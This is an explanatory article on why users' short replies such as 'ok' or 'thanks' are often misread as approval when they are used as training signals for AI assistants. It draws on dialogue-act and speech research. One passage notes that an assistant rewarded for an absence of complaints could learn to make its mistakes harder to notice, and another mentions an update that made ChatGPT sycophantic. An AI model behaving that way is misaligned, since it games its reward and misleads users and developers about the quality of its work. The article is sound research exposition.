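# Telling acknowledgment from approval in user feedback used to train AI

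## The several meanings of "ok" and its path into training

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT train them partly on people's reactions to their answers. Some reactions come from paid contractors who rate answers and some from thumbs-up buttons, but most of what users send back is ordinary conversation, such as "ok", "yes", "thanks" or simply the next request. Developers increasingly use these replies as training data, so they need to know what each reply implies about the answer before it. This is hard with short friendly replies, because an "ok" may mean that the user thought the answer was good or only that the user read it. The two look the same in a stored conversation, and if developers mistake acknowledgment for approval, they reward the assistant for an answer the user didn't approve of.

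Consider one user who types "ok" on four occasions:

- (a) The assistant has just explained how the office backup system works.
- (b) The assistant has asked, "Shall I delete the old files?"
- (c) The assistant has failed for the third time to repair a spreadsheet formula, and the user has given up and will do it by hand.
- (d) The assistant has finished the draft of a letter, and the user likes it.

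After the explanation, "ok" is an acknowledgment, a reply showing that the user heard, understood or is following, with no judgment of quality. *Non-Sentential Utterances in Dialogue* (2015), a work on classifying sentence fragments, gives "yeah", "right" and "mhm" as typical forms. An acknowledgment is weak evidence even of understanding. *An Empirical Model of Acknowledgment for Spoken-Language Systems* points out that when a user answers "Okay" to a set of directions, the person giving them still cannot rely on the user having understood them as intended. The user could reply "ok" even if the explanation of the backup system were wrong or they had misread it.

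After the question about the files, "ok" is a go-ahead, a reply that answers the assistant's question or accepts its offer. The user wants the deletion to happen, but it has not happened yet, so there is no result to judge. Linguists call what an utterance does in a conversation (asking, accepting, acknowledging, assessing) its dialogue act, and an international standard, ISO 24617-2, sets out how to label such acts. *The ISO Standard for Dialogue Act Annotation, Second Edition* (Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues, 2020) notes that the full meaning of an answer or acceptance depends on something said earlier. A program that processes the "ok" without the question before it cannot recognise it as a go-ahead.

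The "ok" after the broken formula is courtesy, which here means thanks, praise for effort or a friendly closing given out of politeness, whatever the result. People are often warmer than this when they give up. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) gives the example "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own", which uses only kind words but follows a failure.

Only the "ok" after the letter is approval, a reply that judges the result good. A verdict is any reply that judges the result, good or bad, so approval and "that's wrong" are both verdicts. The other three replies are indirect evidence of quality. Someone who lets the assistant delete files presumably found the plan sensible, and someone who acknowledges an explanation at least did not object to it, but a user can do either after a mediocre answer. Approval is limited too, because it only reports what the user thinks,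 and a user who likes a letter will approve it even if it has the wrong date.

A single reply can do two of these things at once. "Great, now do the next one" may approve the item just finished and also order the next, or "great" may only mark the move between tasks, as it often does in speech. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, quote a real example: "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". They count its opening as positive and the rest as negative, presumably because the answer had stopped short. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into parts and label a part "Null" when it gives no reliable direction for improving the original answer. By that rule, "now do the next one" gives no direction for improving the item before it, and a bare "great" probably gives none either, because it names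 no property of the answer.

Words that sound like praise can mean something else. Bunt (2019), in *Guidelines for using ISO standard 24617-2*, gives the reply "Some coffee would be great, thanks" as an example of accepting an offer. The speaker hasn't had the coffee yet, so "great" cannot be a judgment of it. Bunt advises human annotators to put themselves in the listener's place and ask what the speaker meant.

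Two research fields also use the phrase "positive feedback" to mean different things. In the ISO standard, feedback concerns how a participant processed what the other said, such as whether they heard, understood or agreed with it. Thanking someone normally implies positive feedback in that sense. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) use the phrase for a user confirming that a chat model did a good job, as in "Thank you!" A developer who borrows labels from dialogue research without noticing the difference will count a user's understanding of a response as approval of it.

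### Why developers want ordinary replies

Research on recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show, usually divides evidence about what people like into explicit and implicit feedback. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes explicit feedback as direct input about preferences, such as a rating or an answer to a question about one's interests, and implicit feedback as interactions from which a system infers preferences, such as viewing or saving an item. Ratings are clear but few people give them, while behaviour is plentiful but ambiguous. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the example of a purchase that was a gift.

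Typed replies fit this division awkwardly because they are sometimes plainly evaluative, yet nobody asked for an evaluation. Researchers disagree on what to call them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat "thank you!" and "that's wrong" as explicit cues and reserve "implicit" for cases such as a user who silently moves on to the next question, whereas Liu and colleagues call the whole class implicit. For training, it is more useful to divide feedback by whether someone requested it. Explicit feedback is then a response to a request for a rating, and implicit feedback is evidence of preference taken from behaviour or ordinary replies. A thumbs-up button is a standing request, so a click on it is explicit. All four "ok"s are implicit, including the one that expresses approval.

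Implicit feedback is attractive mainly because the alternatives are expensive or intrusive. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the assistant's answers. Asking users for ratings is cheaper, but it interrupts them, and only a small, unusually expressive minority respond. Users send ordinary replies without being asked. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, point out that the supply of paid annotation grows with the labelling budget, while the supply of conversation grows with use. Yet companies typically don't use these conversations for training, which Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, regard as a large missed opportunity.

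Another argument for using user feedback is its quality. The user knows what they wanted, while a contractor has to guess, even after reading the whole conversation. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, also argue that users notice faults that an AI model judging the same answers tends to miss. Simulated users are a low-cost substitute for real ones, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding-tool company Cursor observe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. These arguments are strongest for replies with content, such as a correction or an error message. They are much weaker for "ok", because the user may know exactly what was wrong with the answer without having typed any of it.

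### From reply to reward

Training an assistant on users' replies starts with a log, the stored record of conversations. A developer extracts units from the log, each with three parts: the conversation up to some point, the assistant's response, and the user's next message. In the letter example, these are the request, the draft and "ok".

The feedback reader then turns the user's reply into a training label. This classifier is often a language model with written instructions and a list of categories. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is a public example of the whole chain. It takes conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and uses a language model to sort users' follow-up messages into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The feedback reader chooses neutral ambiguity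 unless there is strong evidence for another level. The researchers then search the neutral group for hidden approval and drop the rest of it. The other four levels become the numbers 1 to 4.

Developers then use these numbers as labels to train a reward model, which learns to score responses, and use its scores to train the assistant. The reward model receives the conversation and the response as input and learns to predict the label. The input doesn't include the user's reply, so the model is useful for scoring new responses that no user has seen. This also makes a misread "ok" hard to find later, because the training data keeps only the number.

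Peng and colleagues compute the score from three probabilities. If $y$ is the label that the model expects a response to get, the score is

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

A response with probabilities of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.3 scores 3.05 on the scale from 1 to 4. If the feedback reader takes the "ok" after the failed spreadsheet repair for explicit satisfaction and labels the response 4, training pushes up all three probabilities for that response and, to some degree, for similar ones.

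In the last step, reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please, explains the procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. A reward model built from user replies can be one of several such signals. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues turn users' responses to the current version of a coding model into reward signals, then release the new version if it passes a set of tests. They can do this as often as every five hours, so a misread reply can affect the model people use later the same day.

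Some developers skip the reward model and fine-tune the assistant directly, continuing its training on selected examples. In the simplest version, the feedback reader picks the responses users seemed to like, and the assistant trains to reproduce them. Kongsilp does this every night with a small model. With this method, if the feedback reader mislabels a failed response as one the user liked, the assistant trains to reproduce the failure.

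Kleine Buening and colleagues remove the separate reader as well. They show the model the user's follow-up message and recompute how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) of its earlier response now is. The training signal for a token is the logarithm of a ratio:

$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{token} \mid \text{conversation, follow-up})}{P(\text{token} \mid \text{conversation})}$$

Both probabilities also depend on the part of the response before the token. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence and complains. Given the complaint, the superfluous words become less probable, so $A$ is negative for them and training discourages them. A bare "ok" provides much less information. Whether it raises or lowers the probability of any token depends on what the model takes "ok" to mean in that context, so the task of interpreting the feedback now falls to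 the model.

### Two errors and what they cost

A feedback reader that looks for approval can make two kinds of error. It can label a reply as approval when it isn't, which is called a false accept, or it can miss real approval. (Kongsilp uses "false accept" more narrowly, for a "no" that the reader takes for a "yes".) Many readers can also abstain, which means giving no label to a reply whose meaning is unclear. Abstaining prevents false accepts, but it also accounts for most of the real approval that readers miss, because an "ok" from a satisfied user looks unclear.

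Some false accepts do more harm than others. The explanation of the backup system may well have been good, in which case its positive label is correct by luck. Across many such replies, the labels mostly add noise because users acknowledge good and bad explanations alike. The go-ahead is credited to the wrong thing, the question just before it, so the assistant earns a reward for asking, however the deletion turns out. The polite "ok" after the failed repair is the worst case because the label marks a failure as a success, and training on it teaches the assistant to repeat the failure.

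Discarding every doubtful reply can also make a model worse, because unmistakable praise is rare in chat logs and the remaining data may be clean but too small to train on. A system that counts only enthusiastic replies as approval also learns the tastes of enthusiastic people, while users who express satisfaction with a dry "ok" drop out of the data. This brings back some of the bias toward expressive users that developers hoped to escape by not relying on ratings.

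Making a classifier less likely to mistake other replies for approval can make it miss more real approvals. Suppose a hypothetical log contains 1,000 bare "ok"s: 400 acknowledgments, 400 go-aheads, 100 courtesies and 100 approvals. A classifier that finds 80 of the approvals and wrongly accepts 10% of the other replies produces 170 positive labels, of which 90 are wrong. Because approval is rare, even a small error rate on the other replies can produce more wrong labels than correct ones. If the developer makes the classifier stricter, so that it wrongly accepts 2% of the other replies but finds only 40 approvals, 18 of its 58 positive labels are wrong and it misses 60 approvals instead of 20.

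Besides adjusting strictness, a developer can show the reader the assistant's previous turn. The reader can then recognise "Shall I delete the old files?" as a question and set aside the "ok"s that only give permission, without losing any approval of the letter. The previous turn helps less with an "ok" said out of courtesy, because the assistant may present its work as finished after either a failed repair or a good draft. To tell those two "ok"s apart, the reader needs to know something about how the work turned out, or about the two failed attempts that came before.

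## What acknowledgments do in conversation

People usually interpret each other's "ok"s without much thought. Linguists and psychologists have studied how they do this for decades, mostly using recordings of people talking to each other. This research explains why people say "ok" so often and why it seldom expresses a judgment. The findings apply only partly to AI assistants, because users type instead of speaking and may be less polite to a program than to a person.

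### Evidence of understanding

A speaker can't observe whether the listener understood, so the two must establish it together. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, call this process grounding. Two people have grounded a remark once both believe that the listener understood it well enough for current purposes. In one of the British conversations in the paper, a man asks how much time Norman gets off. His companion says "pardon", the man repeats the question, and the companion replies, "oh, only Friday and Monday". The man can conclude that his companion understood the question only after hearing an answer that fits it.

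Listeners can give evidence of understanding in five ways, which Clark and Schaefer rank roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. continuing to pay attention
2. starting a relevant next turn, such as an answer
3. acknowledging, with "uh huh", "yeah" or a nod
4. demonstrating some of what they understood, for example by paraphrasing it
5. repeating the speaker's words exactly

A typed "ok" belongs to the third grade. The listener claims to have understood, but the speaker can't check that as they could with a paraphrase. In another of the recordings, someone asks who "evaluates" a property, and the other person names the building society's surveyor. The questioner then explains that he meant who decides the asking price. They discovered the misunderstanding because the question required a substantive answer. If he had made a statement instead, the other person could have just said "m", and neither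 of them might have noticed.

None of the five grades measures quality. When Clark and Schaefer write that an attentive listener "remains satisfied" with what the speaker has said, they mean the listener is satisfied with their own understanding of it. A user who can repeat the assistant's explanation of the backup system word for word may still think it was poor. The terminology is also a problem because Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, count exclamations such as "gosh" and "good God" as acknowledgments, though these express a reaction as well as understanding.

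How often people acknowledge a contribution depends on things that have little to do with its quality. Clark and Schaefer expect listeners to give more evidence of understanding when the material is complicated or a mistake would matter. They also cite a count in which questioners followed an answer with a word such as "m" 36% of the time face to face and 50% on the telephone, presumably because nobody can see a nod on the telephone.

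The difference between speakers can be larger still. Allwood (1992), in *Feedback in Second Language Acquisition*, compared 20 adults who were learning a new language with six people speaking their own. Feedback such as "yes" and "mm" made up 19.5% of the learners' words and 6.8% of the native speakers'. Six people are too few for a precise comparison, but it is unlikely that the learners approved of what they heard three times as often. A developer who counted every acknowledgment as approval would probably conclude that users with limited English were the most satisfied.

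### What a bare "ok" leaves open

Allwood, Nivre and Ahlsén (1992), in *On the Semantics and Pragmatics of Linguistic Feedback*, distinguish four things people tell each other through feedback: whether they are still in contact, whether they perceived the message, whether they understood it, and what their attitude to it is. Suppose again that the assistant has explained the backup system and the user types "ok". The user is evidently still there, has presumably read the message and claims to have understood it. But we don't know their attitude. They may find the explanation excellent, or think it is too long and the backup system is badly designed.

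An acknowledgment shows some willingness to continue the conversation. Allwood and Ahlsén (1999) describe the first three functions of conversational feedback as showing that the listener is willing and able to continue contact, to perceive and to understand. This willingness is easy to mistake for approval because someone who cooperates sounds content.

A transcript in Allwood (1995), *On the Contextual Determination of Communicative Functions*, shows how acknowledgment can differ from approval. A researcher is about to record students discussing a topic he has chosen. One student asks whether they can all have different topics. The researcher replies that this would make discussion difficult, and the student jokes that this is the fun of it. The researcher ignores the joke and tells them that they will get this topic. After a pause, the student says "m". Allwood classifies the "m" as acceptance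 and as a signal for the researcher to continue. The student had argued against the decision twice, but a feedback reader that saw only the last two turns would find no sign of the disagreement.

Listeners also say "uh huh" and make similar sounds partway through someone else's story or explanation. The sociologist Emanuel Schegloff called these sounds continuers in *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement* (1982). As Clark and Brennan summarise his argument, a listener who says "uh huh" passes up an opportunity to ask for clarification, and the speaker infers from this that the listener has understood so far. On this account, the speaker would have to make a further inference to conclude that the listener approves.

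Continuers in the strict sense are backchannels, short signals of attention that do not take over the turn. They hardly exist in typed chat, because the user normally replies after the assistant's message is complete. The closest equivalent is an "ok" sent between parts of an explanation. An assistant that explains how to set up a printer one step at a time, waiting after each, may get six "ok"s, but it may get one or none if it gives the same instructions in a single message. A developer who rewarded each "ok" would therefore teach the assistant to split up its instructions.

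Going along with what someone is telling you also differs from sharing their view of it. Stivers (2008), in *Stance, Alignment, and Affiliation During Storytelling*, calls going along "alignment" and sharing the view "affiliation". She found that continuers such as "mm hm" show only alignment, whereas a nod in the middle of a story also suggests that the listener shares the teller's attitude to the events. At the climax, however, storytellers who get only a nod try to draw out a fuller response.

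This suggests that the meaning of an "ok" depends on when the user says it. Halfway through a task, a user has little reason to say more. After the assistant presents the finished letter, a reaction to the letter would be natural, so a bare "ok" may even be a slightly negative sign. The analogy with storytelling is loose, though, because affiliation concerns the events in the story and not how well the teller told it. Also, some users type "ok" after everything.

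### How the previous turn changes the reply

Many turns in conversation come in twos, such as a question and its answer or an offer and its acceptance. Schegloff and his colleague Harvey Sacks called these adjacency pairs in 1973. After one person produces the first part, the other is expected to produce the second. Listeners interpret what comes next accordingly, so a single word can do many jobs depending on what it follows.

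Allwood's 1995 paper illustrates how the meaning of "yes" depends on what it answers. Someone who says "yes" after "It's raining" is agreeing. After "Can you come to the party?", they are accepting an invitation, and after "Close the door", they are undertaking to close it. After a negative sentence such as "It isn't raining", "Yes, it is" is an objection, while "No, it isn't" expresses agreement. If the assistant writes "The old version isn't needed any more" and the user replies "no", the user probably agrees, but a feedback reader that looked only at the user's word could label it a complaint.

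The speaker's role matters as well. In Allwood's example, "ice cream" is an offer when the seller says it and an order when the customer does. Similarly, "done" from an assistant usually announces a result, but from a user following instructions it means they have completed a step and are ready for the next.

The table applies this reasoning to three common replies. Its readings are defaults inferred from research on human conversation, and the rest of a chat can override any of them.

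| Assistant's previous turn | "ok" | "yes" | "thanks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement: "The backup runs at midnight." | Acknowledgment | Agreement with the statement, or acknowledgment | Courtesy for the information |
| Question: "Is the letter for your landlord?" | Unclear, because it doesn't answer the question | Go-ahead, in the form of an answer | Unclear, because it doesn't answer the question |
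| Offer: "Shall I continue?" | Go-ahead | Go-ahead | Probably a go-ahead, possibly a polite refusal |
| Request for an opinion: "Does the letter sound right?" | Lukewarm approval, or acknowledgment of the question | Approval | Courtesy that avoids the question |
| Finished work: "Here is the letter." | Acknowledgment of receipt, possibly approval | Unclear, possibly approval | Courtesy, often as a closing |

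A bare "yes" is a direct verdict only when the assistant has asked for one. Developers can therefore make approval easier to recognise by having the assistant ask whether the letter sounds right. However, the question interrupts the user, and its wording may encourage them to say yes.

Other pairs can produce replies that look like approval. Clark and Schaefer list apologies, which people commonly answer with something like "Oh, that's all right". If the assistant writes "Sorry about that, here is the corrected formula", a user who replies "that's all right" may be accepting the apology without having tried the formula. They also list assessments, which invite agreement. If the assistant writes "This version is much clearer" and the user replies "yes", that is weaker evidence than if the user had said it was clearer unprompted.

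ISO 24617-2, the standard for labelling dialogue acts, has separate categories for several of these replies. Bunt (2015), in *Data categories for dialogue acts*, gives the definitions from the 2012 edition, since replaced by a second edition (ISO, 2020) that ISO confirmed in May 2026. Positive feedback, such as "Uh-huh" or "Okay", means only that the speaker has successfully processed what the other person said. A speaker who agrees, as in "Exactly", expresses the belief that a proposition is true. A speaker who accepts an offer, as in "Yes please", expresses the wish that the other person carry out the proposed action.

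Bunt explains in the annotation guidelines that accepting an offer implies positive feedback, because nobody can accept an offer without having understood it. Positive feedback does not imply acceptance, since a person can understand an offer and turn it down. A separate category covers feedback about how well the other person understood, and Bunt's example is "Correct!" When an assistant restates a request and the user types "Correct!", the user is confirming that the assistant understood the request, possibly before it has done any work.

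The 2012 edition has no category for judging a result. An annotator would probably label "That's a good letter" as giving information, perhaps with an added sentiment marker, whose values the standard leaves open. A developer can therefore use the standard's categories to set aside acknowledgments and go-aheads but has to add one for approval. Bunt tells human annotators to choose the less specific category when there is no real evidence for a more specific one, and this rule would also suit a feedback reader. A reader following it would label an "ok" that might be approval as an acknowledgment.

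### Closings and politeness

Schegloff and Sacks observed that before a conversation ends, one speaker will often say "okay" or "well" and add nothing, which gives the other a last chance to bring something up. If the other person also has nothing to add, both say goodbye. Bunt similarly notes in his guidelines that "okay" can signal that a conversation may close, and in his definition of thanking, he mentions that people who thank someone often want to end the conversation.

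A user who ends a chat with "ok, thanks" may therefore have what they need or have given up on the spreadsheet formula, because both kinds of user are leaving. Users can also leave without a word, since nobody expects them to say goodbye to a program. Whether a chat ends with thanks depends partly on the user's manners.

Closings are also difficult to interpret because there is no later message to check them against, unless the user returns or the developer can find out whether the work succeeded. Bunt recommends that annotators who need high accuracy look at how a dialogue continued after the reply in question. For example, if a user says "great" and then reports an error, the second message shows that "great" was premature.

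Politeness also makes praise easier to give than criticism. People tend to agree quickly and plainly, but they delay disagreement, soften it and give reasons. Conversation analysts call this pattern a preference for agreement, a term that describes how people talk and not what they privately want. In Allwood's transcript, the researcher never says "no" to the student's idea. He repeats it, pauses and explains why it would be difficult. The student later accepts the researcher's decision with a single "m".

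Users may be blunter with an assistant than the researcher was with the student, because a program has no feelings to hurt. Criticism would still take more work than saying "thanks", since a useful complaint has to identify the fault and usually say what the user wanted instead. The assistant can make complaining harder by announcing that it has fixed the formula, because the user then has to contradict it. Since complaining takes more effort and politeness gives users little reason to do it, an unprompted "that's wrong" is probably stronger evidence of a bad answer than an unprompted "great" is of a good one.

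### When moving on suggests satisfaction

Acknowledgments may still deserve some weight as evidence of approval. A user who typed "ok" and moved on could have objected but didn't, and dissatisfied users presumably object more often than satisfied ones. People make a similar inference in conversation. According to Clark and Schaefer, when someone answers a question without asking for clarification, the absence of that request is part of the evidence that they understood the question.

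Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence of understanding, because if they relied only on the absence of complaints, they would often assume understanding without good reason. The absence of complaints is even weaker evidence that an answer was good. Someone who doesn't understand a question has an immediate reason to ask about it, because they can't answer otherwise. But a user who gets a mediocre answer can often use it as it is, improve it themselves or look elsewhere without complaining.

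How much the absence of a complaint is worth depends on two probabilities. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are good, $d$ the probability that a user notices when an answer is bad, and $r$ the probability that a user who notices will report it. If users never complain about good answers, then

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{no complaint}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-dr)}$$

Suppose 70% of answers are good. A programmer who runs the assistant's code straight away might notice 90% of the bad answers and report 90% of those, because the project can't continue until the code works. If this programmer doesn't complain, the probability that the answer was good rises from 70% to about 92%. Now suppose a user asks for a translation into a language they can't read. They might notice only 10% of the bad translations, and even if they also report 90% of those, the probability rises only to about 72% when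 they don't complain.

The result is the same 72% for a user who notices 90% of faults and reports 10% of them, such as someone who finds the wrong date in a letter and corrects it by hand. This is probably common, because people in conversation try to minimise the work they do between them, according to the principle of least collaborative effort, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed in 1986 and Clark and Brennan adopt. Changing a date takes two seconds, while explaining the mistake to the assistant and checking a new draft takes longer. Repeated failure also discourages reporting. By the third broken formula, the user has seen that reporting the problem doesn't get it fixed, so $r$ may be lowest when the assistant is doing worst.

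What the user does next can strengthen the inference. Clark and Schaefer point out that carrying on shows acceptance of the previous turn only if the next turn is relevant to it. In one recording, a man asks for the name of a boy the other speaker has mentioned, and she goes on to talk about other pupils as if he had said nothing. Similarly, a user who moves from the letter to a question about dinner reveals little about what they thought of the letter. A user who writes "now translate it into French" is using the letter, so they probably consider it good enough to build on, although they may not have checked the date.

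A developer who wants to use missing complaints as evidence could therefore count them only on tasks where users test the result and need it to work. Even on those tasks, the model is rewarded for avoiding complaints, which it can do by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that are harder to notice. Making mistakes harder to notice lowers $d$ in the formula, and the log then contains as few complaints as if the answers had improved.

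## Classifying "okay" and "yeah" from words, sound and context

By the 1990s, speech researchers were training programs to work out what people were doing when they said "okay" or "yeah", in order to improve speech recognition and build telephone systems that could follow a conversation. Developers can learn from their studies how reliably people and programs interpret these short replies, and which clues help. However, none of the researchers labelled approval as a separate category, so their results concern acknowledgment, which a feedback reader should set aside, more than the approval it is looking for.

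### Backchannels and agreements on the telephone

Several of the studies used Switchboard, a collection of recorded American phone calls between strangers about topics such as recycling or sports. For *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech*, Stolcke, Ries and colleagues had eight linguistics students label 1,155 of the calls, or about 205,000 utterances, with 42 dialogue acts. Backchannels such as "uh-huh" made up 19% of the utterances, agreements such as "that's exactly it" 5%, appreciations such as "I can imagine" 2% and "yes" answers 1%.

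Of these, appreciations are closest to approval, but they usually concern the other person's news. In one call, a student mentions that he is trying to graduate, and the other caller says "Oh, good for you" and "That's great". She is pleased for him and isn't judging how well he explained it. Similarly, a user who types "great" when an assistant reports that their flight is on time may only be pleased about the flight.

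Jurafsky, Shriberg and colleagues, in *Lexical, Prosodic, and Syntactic Cues for Dialog Acts*, counted which words people used for four of the dialog acts in the same calls. They separated backchannels by whether the listener then stayed silent or went on to speak.

| Word | Backchannel, then silence | Backchannel, then more speech | Agreement | Answer to a yes-no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
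| "uh-huh" | 11,704 | 1,402 | 443 | 401 |
| "yeah" | 6,961 | 4,773 | 3,304 | 1,596 |
| "okay" | 274 | 243 | 94 | Not among the common forms |

A program that treated every "yeah" in this table as agreement would be wrong four times out of five. "Uh-huh" is much less ambiguous, since 94% of its uses here are backchannels.

Evaluations had a more distinctive form. Of the 1,150 evaluations with a grammatical subject, 80% used "that", as in "that's good", and speakers used a small set of adjectives such as "great", "nice" and "terrible". A feedback reader could therefore look for an evaluative adjective, which "okay" and "yeah" usually lack. But Jurafsky and colleagues counted only utterances they already considered evaluations, so their count doesn't measure how often people say "that's good" for some other reason.

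To label the calls automatically, Stolcke and colleagues combined two kinds of probability. For each dialogue act, they trained a model of the words people typically use to perform it. They also trained a "discourse grammar", which estimates how likely each act is given the acts before it. If $W$ stands for the words of a conversation and $U$ for a possible sequence of labels, the program chooses

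$$U^{*} = \arg\max_U P(U)\,P(W \mid U)$$

The program labelled 54.3% of utterances correctly from the words alone, 68.2% when it also used the frequency of each act, and 71.0% when it took the two preceding acts into account. The chance baseline was 35%, roughly what a program would get by labelling everything a statement. Human labellers agreed with each other 84% of the time.

The preceding acts thus added less than three percentage points. This average over all utterances is weak evidence against the idea that a reply such as "yeah" depends heavily on the previous turn. About half of the utterances were statements or opinions, most of which a program can recognise without context. The discourse grammar also used only the type of each preceding act, not its content.

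Percentages of agreement can also mislead, because two people who label at random will sometimes choose the same label. Researchers usually correct for this with a statistic called kappa. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 0 when labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The Switchboard labellers had a kappa of 0.80, which is high for this kind of work.

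### What the voice adds

Backchannels and agreements were among the hardest acts to tell apart because they share words such as "right" and "yeah". In *Can Prosody Aid the Automatic Classification of Dialog Acts in Conversational Speech?*, Shriberg, Bates and colleagues (1998) tested this distinction separately. They used equal numbers of each act, so guessing would be right half the time, and measured how much prosody (the pitch, loudness and timing of speech) helped a program tell them apart.

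| Evidence | Larger test (2,520 utterances) | Smaller test (214 utterances) |
|---|---|---|
| Prosody only | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| Words only | 68.6% | 81.0% |
| Words and prosody | 76.9% | 84.7% |

Agreements tended to be longer and louder than backchannels, which were more than three times as likely to be the only thing the person said in that turn. The two tests differ mainly because, in the larger one, software located the start and end of each utterance and the researchers discarded cases where it had failed. This removed many very short "yeah"s, which would have been easy to recognise as backchannels.

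Testing on equal numbers of backchannels and agreements makes the task look easier than it would be in a real log. In Switchboard, backchannels were nearly four times as common as agreements. In the larger test, a program using words alone was right 68.6% of the time. If it were that accurate on each class in a log of 400 backchannels and 100 agreements, it would find about 69 of the agreements but also label about 126 backchannels as agreements. Only 35% of its "agreement" labels would be correct, or about 45% if it also used prosody.

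The labels used for training and testing were also somewhat unreliable. To save time, the students had worked from transcripts without listening to the calls, and they were told to choose "backchannel" when in doubt. When one of the most experienced students listened to some of the calls, she changed about 4% of her "backchannel" labels to "agreement". In a second round, after the researchers had told her that this was the most common correction, she changed about 10%. Shriberg and colleagues give the example of "right" and an emphatic "right!", which looked the same in the transcripts. A cautious default like this one, which resembles Bunt's rule for doubtful cases, makes the rarer, more enthusiastic reply look rarer than it is.

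### Ten uses of "okay"

*Affirmative Cue Words in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Gravano, Hirschberg and Beňuš, 2012) is the most detailed study of these words. It uses the Columbia Games Corpus, about nine hours of recordings in which 13 people played computer games in pairs. In one game, a player described where an image was on the screen, and a partner behind a curtain tried to put it in the same place. This is closer to working with an assistant than a chat between strangers is, because one person gives instructions and the other carries them out.

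The players said "okay", "yeah", "right" and eight similar words 5,456 times, which was 7.8% of everything they said. Three labellers, who could read and hear the conversations, assigned each occurrence to one of ten functions. "Okay" was the most common word and was used for all ten functions.

| Function | Meaning or example | Number of "okay"s |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "I believe what you said" or "I agree" | 1,092 |
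| Start of a topic | "Okay, the owl is blinking" | 543 |
| Agreement and end of a topic | Agrees and finishes the matter | 218 |
| Backchannel | "I hear you, please continue" | 120 |
| Agreement and start of a topic | Agrees and moves on | 65 |
| Return from a task | "I've finished what I was doing" | 32 |
| Ordinary adjective | "I think that's okay" | 18 |
| Stalling | Keeps the turn, like a long "um" | 15 |
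| End of a topic | "So that's done. Okay." | 6 |
| Check | "I'm stopping now, okay?" | 6 |

For the other 150 "okay"s, the labellers reached no majority or couldn't decide. "Okay" directly evaluates something only when it is used as an ordinary adjective, which accounts for less than 1% of the total. One player praises a result by saying "that was good okay", but the praise is in "that was good", and the labellers marked the "okay" as the end of a topic.

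Agreement is the largest category, and a developer could easily mistake it for approval. The labelling guidelines apply it to a player who accepts an instruction, for example by saying "okay" when told to move an object to the left of the yellow mermaid. They also apply it to an "okay" that follows a comment such as "Great". The category therefore covers believing a statement, accepting an instruction and agreeing with a judgment. A developer who rewarded all three would mostly be rewarding the first two.

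The labellers' kappa was 0.745 overall but only 0.570 for agreements versus backchannels, even though they could hear the speakers' voices. Gravano and colleagues suggest that the distinction may be harder for people who listen to a conversation afterwards than for those taking part. Someone reading user feedback also comes to the conversation afterwards.

The researchers then trained programs to identify the six most common functions. Their best program, a support vector machine, had the error rates below, depending on the evidence it used. "So far" means that it used nothing after the first pause following the word.

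| Evidence | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None (always choosing agreement) | 56.4% |
| Acoustic features only | 41.3% |
| A simple rule based on which word it is | 27.7% |
| Text so far | 21.4% |
| Text and sound so far | 17.4% |
| Text of the whole conversation | 16.8% |
| Text and sound of the whole conversation | 14.3% |
| Human labellers | 9.3% to 11.0%, depending on the estimate |

The text-only program's error rate fell by 4.6 percentage points when it could use the text that followed the word, and by 4.0 points when it could use sound instead. Adding sound to the whole text reduced the error rate by only a further 2.5 points. The most informative clues were the word's position within its stretch of speech and within the turn. The neighbouring words and the word's duration also ranked high, ahead of loudness and pitch. In an earlier study of the same recordings, *Classification of Discourse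 Functions of Affirmative Words in Spoken Dialogue*, Gravano, Benus and colleagues also found that text features did better than acoustic ones in every task.

These results are encouraging for typed chat, which has only text, but they probably make text look slightly more useful than it is. The text features include the number of words between pauses, which a program can count only if it knows when people paused. The researchers also left out the roughly 5% of words for which no label won a majority, and these are presumably the hardest to classify.

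How well the program did also depended on the distinction. It could separate words that acknowledged or agreed from all the others with an error rate of 5.9% from text, compared with about 3% for people. Distinguishing between kinds of acknowledgment was much harder. Researchers often measure this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a program's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases it finds):

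$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect program scores 1. For "okay", the best program scored 0.88 on topic openings and 0.82 on agreements but only 0.51 on backchannels, even when it could use sound. A feedback reader may therefore be good at recognising an "okay" as some kind of positive response but poor at working out which kind.

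### Hearing "okay" with and without its context

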